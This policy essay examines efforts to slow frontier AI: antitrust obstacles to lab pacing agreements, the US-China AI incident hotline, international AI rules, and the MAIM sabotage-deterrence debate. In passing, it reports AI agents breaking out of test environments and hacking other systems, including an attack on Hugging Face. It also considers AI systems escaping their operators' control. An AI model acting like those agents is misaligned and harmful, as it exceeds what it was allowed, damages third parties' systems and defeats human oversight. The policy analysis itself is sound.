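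Each lab also needs to know whether the others have stopped. Anyone can see a lab withdraw a product, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is still training the next one. If one of five labs thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to comply, and that they decide independently, it should put the chance that all four comply at 66%. If the agreement also includes ten Chinese labs, each just as likely to comply, the chance falls to 23%. A lab that wants to carry on can also usually argue that some rival hasn't quite stopped, especially if the agreement doesn't specify which experiments it covers.

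In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each lab give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the lab was following its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Evaluators could confirm that a lab was keeping to an agreed pace, but the labs would first have to agree on one, which may be illegal.

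### What competitors may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab acting on its own may delay a model for as long as it likes, but if two labs agree to delay their models, a court may treat them like two airlines that agree to fly fewer planes. A court can infer an agreement from what the labs say and do, even if they sign nothing.

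Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, regardless of any benefits. They judge others by their effect on competition, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition improves safety along with everything else.

In 1969, the US Justice Department brought a case closer to the labs' situation, accusing American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled. They had allegedly suppressed a technology that protected the public, while the labs want more time to develop one. But like the alleged agreement among carmakers, an agreement among labs would have competitors improve their products more slowly.

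Labs can do some things together without much legal risk, such as publishing safety research or lobbying the government. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, the Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue. Customers could still sue, though, and collect triple damages if they win. After Anthropic raised the idea in June 2026 of a coordinated, verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

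An antitrust waiver would protect labs from antitrust suits only for the conduct it covers. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Such an exemption would let labs warn each other about a new hacking technique, but not agree to train more slowly.

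An American waiver would have no effect on European competition law. Constantin points out that companies have no European authority to ask for one. Since 2004, companies in Europe have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption.

### A request, a reply and a lawsuit

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

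He wanted labs to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He believed a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. According to Huamani, he asked the US government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions, and acknowledged the antitrust problem. He wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

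Altman backed him the same day. He told Oreskovic in an interview that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). Two days later he said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law, and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

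On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's response as the acceptance, and the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own.

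The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement, since executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to act on it. Lehane's remark is more useful to them because it describes direct contact, but working together on safety isn't the same as agreeing on a pace. They would also have to show that they lost something, which may be hard because both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling better models by November. Even a weak case could discourage coordination, because lawyers will advise companies not to request a waiver if the request can become evidence against the company.

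AI companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which Anthropic had requested in 2023. Such guidance would help labs decide what they can discuss, but would not protect them from private suits like this one.

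### Self-policing and its critics

The government offered the labs its approval instead of a waiver. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

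Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how quickly a company improves its models. The outside auditors' job is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass an audit if those controls worked as planned. Amodei called the accord "a start". According to Basu, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished job.

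Critics doubt that the companies should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A joint slowdown could preserve the leaders' positions, but so could a legal limit on the speed of development. This risk is therefore a better reason to keep the labs from writing the rules than to let them race.

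Amodei moved towards legislation in November with his second essay, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress imposed such limits, the labs would not need a private agreement, and no lab would have to accept limits before the others.

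Unlike the subscribers, who are suing the labs for allegedly agreeing to slow down, other critics are suing to make them stop. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A court order to stop would avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would be following the order and not an agreement with each other, but a judge is unlikely to shut down much of an industry.

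Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November, the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

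Amodei's November essay answers this kind of criticism. He accepts that leading the field also accelerates it, but argues that a leader can pull other companies towards safer practices by competing with them for staff and customers. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This may well spread practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to spread a pause, since a lab that pauses gives its rivals a chance to overtake it.

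### If Chinese labs stay outside

A deal among American labs to slow down would delay the frontier for a limited time. Suppose that Chinese labs are seven months behind, the average that Epoch AI found, and that American labs halve their speed. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, they catch up after 14 months. By then, American labs have made seven months' worth of progress, so the deal has delayed the frontier by seven months. A sharper or gentler slowdown would change how long Chinese labs took to catch up, but the delay would still be seven months.

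The delay would be longer if Chinese labs depend on American ones. If half of their progress comes from American models and methods, and that half slows down too, they work at three-quarters speed and need 28 months to catch up. The deal then delays the frontier by 14 months. In this simple model, the delay equals the American lead divided by the share of Chinese progress that is independent of the United States. About 40% of Chinese progress would have to depend on the United States for the deal to gain even one year of the "year or two" that Amodei wants. The slowdown would also use up the whole American lead, which he wants to keep.

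Even a short delay could leave time to fix security flaws, and American labs are likely to build the most dangerous systems first. But the deal would do nothing about the open-weight models that Chinese labs release in the meantime.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous flaws and protect data. Unlike the companies that signed in Seoul, they did not promise to withhold a model if they couldn't make it safe enough.

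The leading American labs say they want international rules, on terms that favour the United States. According to Mills, OpenAI called on 21 September for US-led international technical standards. Amodei's third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance. In November he praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China, and said the United States should pursue cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

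## What governments have agreed so far

The hotline that Amodei praised is the most concrete AI agreement between the United States and China. It is one of the weaker forms of coordination, because each government promises to warn the other of accidents but accepts no limits on the AI it builds. Reaching the agreement still took most of 2026, and neither government has published rules for using the hotline.

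### How the hotline came about

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. A Biden official urged Trump's incoming team to continue them but found it uninterested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. They quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. There he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

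On 20 September, four days before Xi's visit to the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had pressed hardest to reopen those. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but didn't mention the proposal.

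Trump wanted little more than a communication channel. On the day he met Xi, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep it "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Separate statements a day later disclosed what they had settled.

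### One agreement, two names

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Sentinel's *Trump, Xi Agree to Establish Bilateral Communication Channel for AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the American text. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which describes a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". Both versions contain the same few provisions. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page, light on detail.

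Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers this name because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the term. Xinhua's report on the leaders' November meeting used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

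The wording matters because American usage counts even a customer-service chatbot as SI. An "SI incident" could therefore be almost anything, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not discuss AI that outperforms people. The two countries have not opened negotiations about ASI, but anyone who reads only the American text could conclude that they have. If they ever do, they will need another term for it.

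### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the US and China.

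In November, Bessent described the hotline a little differently from the September proposal. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The September proposal had instead based alerts on how much harm an incident did. If an American agent broke into a Chinese provincial health portal and did little damage, Washington would probably have to report it under the November wording but might not under the September wording.

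Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but the account doesn't mention a separate round of the AI dialogue, which both governments had promised for November.

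BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a bigger agreement, to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase doesn't appear in Xinhua's account or in Reuters' report of what Bessent said afterwards, and neither government has published a text containing it. It may be a journalist's summary of the hotline and the talk of human control. Until someone produces the guardrails, it's safer to assume that none have been agreed. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but he didn't define the term. Given how he uses it, he may just have meant AI.

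The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters lists two unfinished issues, both about trade: tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce.

### Humans in military decisions

After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would matter more than the hotline. In the same interview he also gave a narrower version, that neither side should launch a *major* military operation without a human involved.

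The two versions would have very different effects. Both countries' warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. Requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" would seem to forbid these guns. If the rule covered only major operations, it would forbid almost nothing, since a general's approval of an invasion would satisfy it whatever the drones did afterwards. US policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and permits autonomous weapons.

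China did not confirm either version. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was a general appeal, much like the one he had made in Washington, and Xinhua reported no agreement about armed forces.

In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. It was not legally binding and created no inspections, but it covered only one decision, which very few people can make and which neither leader wanted to hand to a machine. Each government can now quote the other's words back to it. Neither can do that with the agreement Bessent described in his interview, which is best treated as an American account of a conversation.

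### What a hotline can do

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to install a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text, because leaders can misunderstand each other's speech and interpreters make mistakes.

During the Six-Day War of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the Washington-Moscow hotline to tell Soviet leaders that US carrier aircraft were flying to help the ship. Soviet commanders would have seen the planes anyway, and Johnson's message gave them a harmless explanation before they had to guess.

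The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further, because it changed what crews did. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding. The agreement barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other, and required them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became rarer, although the agreement didn't limit the size of either navy.

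An AI channel could help as Johnson's message did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China finds an American model inside a power grid's control system and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose the US government warns China of 90% of real accidents and falsely reports 20% of attacks as accidents. A warning would then raise China's estimate of the chance of an accident to 82%, and silence would lower it to 11%. If American labs were slow to tell their own government, so that it warned China of only 30% of accidents, a warning would raise the estimate to just 60% and silence would lower it to 47%.

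So a channel does little good unless the labs report quickly. Even with a reliable channel, one accident in ten still goes unreported, and Beijing has much more reason to read that silence as an attack than it would if the channel were less reliable.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A warship flies a flag and its captain reports to an admiral, but an AI agent may be running on a company's servers, and the government may depend on that company to report a problem, as in the Medicare breach. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave labs 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is fast by regulatory standards but too slow for a hotline to be of use. A hotline also connects only two governments, so the US–China channel would not have helped Australia.

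Bessent's phrase about a nation's own models is hard to apply to open-weight ones. If criminals in a third country strip the safeguards from a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may find out after everyone else. Airbnb runs Chinese models in the United States, and it's unclear which government should report a failure in one of them.

At sea, both crews could see and photograph what happened, but a government that deliberately hacks its rival could blame a runaway AI agent, and the victim would struggle to disprove it. Honest warnings are also risky for the sender, because a useful warning has to explain how the agent got in, which may reveal an unpatched flaw or the abilities of an unreleased model. The 1963 hotline connected leaders who could order their forces to stop. If AI systems have really escaped their operators' control, a leader can't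 call them off and can only ask for help shutting down computers.

Finally, a crisis call works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China refused. Trump and Xi's September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu. This suggests both governments know about the problem.

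### What the hotline still lacks

The short memorandum that set up the hotline between the American and Soviet governments in 1963 included an annex on circuits and teleprinters, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The nuclear accident convention of 1986 requires states to report details including the time and place of an accident, its assumed cause and the radioactive material released. A similar convention for AI incidents might require them to report the model involved, the systems it reached, the passwords it took and whether copies are still running.

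No such list exists for the US–China channel. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As far as outsiders can tell, a state that received a warning would have no duty to reply, share evidence or delay retaliation while it investigated.

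Staffing may be the hardest of these gaps to fill. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for talks with rivals about reducing risk. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. Responsibility in China is similarly divided among ministries and security services. Tsinghua CISS adds that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Washington to propose most of the items.

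The dialogue also contains no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The omission is deliberate on the American side, and Trump has said that slowing down would help China catch up (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026).

Starting small still has merit. The September summit brought no breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. The two governments could agree on a list of reportable incidents in a few meetings, without defining AGI or trusting each other's labs. If they can't do that by the middle of 2027, there will be little reason to expect them to agree on a treaty.

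### The wider set of agreements

Other governments have issued more declarations. Most of what they have produced is voluntary, and none of it contains a rule that takes effect when AI outperforms people on most measurable cognitive tasks.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | How it treats the broad capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Nobody | Not mentioned |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Nobody | Early summits discussed severe risks from frontier models |
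| International AI Safety Report | Nobody | Discusses very capable AI, recommends no policy |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody | Works on tests that could help to detect it |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | The panel may study it |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | Companies that put models on the EU market | Uses compute and "high-impact capabilities" instead |

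International AI summits have gained broader support since 2023, but the content of their agreements has weakened. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could evade human oversight. That was the closest any summit came to addressing AI that outperforms humans, and China did not sign. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts had shifted the emphasis to investment and access. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, which contained no such thresholds, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China,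 endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives officials in many countries the same account of the evidence. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but declined to back the second. The summit also encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, and ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed a network of these institutes in November 2024. Their technical staff test models together and compare methods, including tests of agents in several languages. China isn't a member. Governments will want testers who have already worked together if they ever need to agree that a model has crossed some line, but testers from the two most important countries, the United States and China, haven't yet done so.

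### Trump, Xi and the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel writes a yearly summary of research and may not prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

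The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Under the Assembly's resolution, the co-chairs were to summarise the discussion, so the session could not have produced a negotiated text. Governments are to look for "common understandings" around the second session, in New York in 2027.

The Trump administration objects to global rules in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The administration fears that international bodies would burden the industry with bureaucracy, and Trump himself argues that the United States would lose its lead if it held back. The hotline is compatible with this position because it doesn't require a new institution or require labs to slow down.

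Xi argues the opposite. He says that AI should be a public good for all countries and that governments must keep it under human control, and he has promoted a Chinese-backed world organisation for AI cooperation. This appeals to countries without frontier labs, which otherwise have no say. It also suits China, because common rules would restrain the leader in AI more than the follower, and an organisation devoted to sharing AI would give China a place to object to American chip controls. As long as Washington refuses, Beijing can support global rules without having to see how they would restrict its own companies. Neither president has so far offered to accept any limits.

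### Rules with legal force

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but China did not. The treaty requires states that ratify it to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This might help someone whom a government algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit. States can exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would generally not apply to an unreleased model, even one that outperformed human officials.

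The EU's AI Act has much stronger enforcement, although it binds companies and not foreign states. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for first reports, such as two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. The United States and China have yet to agree on such details.

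Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Todd calculated in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. The maximum fines on that amount would total $3 billion. But the law bases fines on the previous year's turnover, which was far lower, so losing access to the European market is the more serious threat.

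The first real test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in question, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Commission can reply that at least one of the Act's duties applies before release, since a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold, even if training is still under way. If the lawyers are right, Europe can regulate the models that labs sell but has little control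 over those they run internally, which will almost certainly include the first model to cross a broad capability threshold.

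## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

None of these agreements stops a government from trying to build ASI before anyone else. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Rivals would not let such a project finish, according to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

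*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state racing to build powerful AI endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone's survival. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would be reluctant to start. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

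States would escalate in steps, first spying on each other's AI projects, then covertly interfering with them, then attacking them openly through computer networks. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure would come near the end, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Governments may be less alarmed than the argument for deterrence assumes. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. They add, correctly, that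 intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. However, preparing such an attack is much easier than ordering it.

### Keeping the threat stable

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* distinguishes the prediction that states will sabotage bids for ASI from the recommendation that governments should rely on this threat and try to make it safer. Critics often conflate the two, but someone could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

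The recommended measures are meant to prevent a panicky attack. Rivals would explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that a target had chances to back down, and keep discussing which projects they considered intolerable. They would build data centres far from towns to limit deaths in an attack. They would also accept inspections, partly so that nobody mistook a data centre serving ordinary customers for an ASI project. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals had no mild way to stop them.

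The strategy has three parts. Deterrence, through MAIM, is aimed at rival great powers, which already have their own chips and labs. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other hostile groups. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces, and making advanced chips at home.

Two of these parts conflict, because a lab that can keep out criminals is also harder for a foreign state to sabotage. Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM might not want labs to adopt the highest level of security. Few governments will ask their best companies to stay vulnerable to foreign spies, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them from theft. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is so large, and so much of it is privately owned, that making it reliably vulnerable would be difficult.

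### Striking first instead of striking back

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize for winning is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can fire, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of 10% for *π*, 100 for *D* and 1 for *I*, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. The paper argues that nothing similar holds back a race to AGI, because the loser would have no credible way to strike back.

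MAIM is meant to supply the missing restraint by having states attack earlier. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that making first strikes official policy would reverse the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on the futility of striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which don't depend on retaliation, and say it needs to hold for only some years, until states can set up something more stable. This answers the objection that MAIM lacks a secure second strike. But the comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the United States and China both do.

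### Seeing the project in time

Satellites could count missile silos, and instruments around the world could detect a nuclear test. A large data centre is also easy to see, but it is hard to tell what it is for. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which Washington might mistake for a push towards superintelligence.

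A government that watches only chips and buildings could also make the opposite mistake and miss an advance that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost much less and needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

False alarms could be common even with good spying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies correctly flag 90% of those but also flag 10% of the harmless ones. Only 32% of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a government that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one about two times in three.

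Arnold also worries about spying, since a state that watches a rival's lab closely enough to judge its progress can usually steal the work too. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to ASI, with or without MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is fairly hopeful, noting that states could deliberately increase both visibility and their ability to sabotage. For now, China probably has the better view of its rival's progress. By Arnold's account, American labs have weak security and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. That helps China deter the United States, the current leader, but it would hurt the United States if a Chinese lab secretly caught up.

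Automated AI research shortens the time rivals have to respond. Delaney thinks MAIM works best if the move from automated research to ASI takes months or years. If it is faster, rivals may notice too late, and if it is much slower, nobody may gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in this range. But suppose a government needs five months to detect a project, confirm what it is and decide what to do. If ASI is 12 months away, the government has seven months left to act. If AI then doubles the speed of research, ASI is only six months away and the government has one month left.

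Five months is not pessimistic, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up remained very uncertain even after weeks of access to internal data. A foreign intelligence service would not have that access, and as AI agents do more of the research, there will be fewer people for it to recruit.

### How much delay sabotage buys

David Abecassis, who later helped Scher and colleagues draft their treaty, doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), he points out that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which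 slowed both countries but didn't stop either, though he admits that the sample is small.

A lab that lost many of its chips to sabotage could recover partly through better algorithms, perhaps within months. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, since nobody can rebuild a destroyed city that quickly. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a lab that lost half its chips could, after about seven and a half months, train whatever it could have trained before the attack. At a sixfold yearly improvement, it would need less than five months. Losing 90% of its chips would set it back about two years at the threefold rate. Recovery would take longer if the lab needed the lost chips for its research on algorithms, and less time if it could quickly rent others.

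Whether such a delay is enough depends on what the attacker wants. If China is seven months behind and fears only American dominance, a seven-month delay lets it catch up. If it fears that ASI will escape human control, the delay only postpones the danger, and China would have to keep attacking as the target's defenses improved.

A delay may also be too mild a punishment to deter anyone. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made this argument in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), noting that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. In the formula above, let *π* now be the chance that a project survives sabotage. If the only penalty is the loss of the project, *D* is zero. With the same 10% chance and cost of 1, racing is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth more than 10, compared with 910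 in the nuclear case. World dominance would presumably be worth more than 10.

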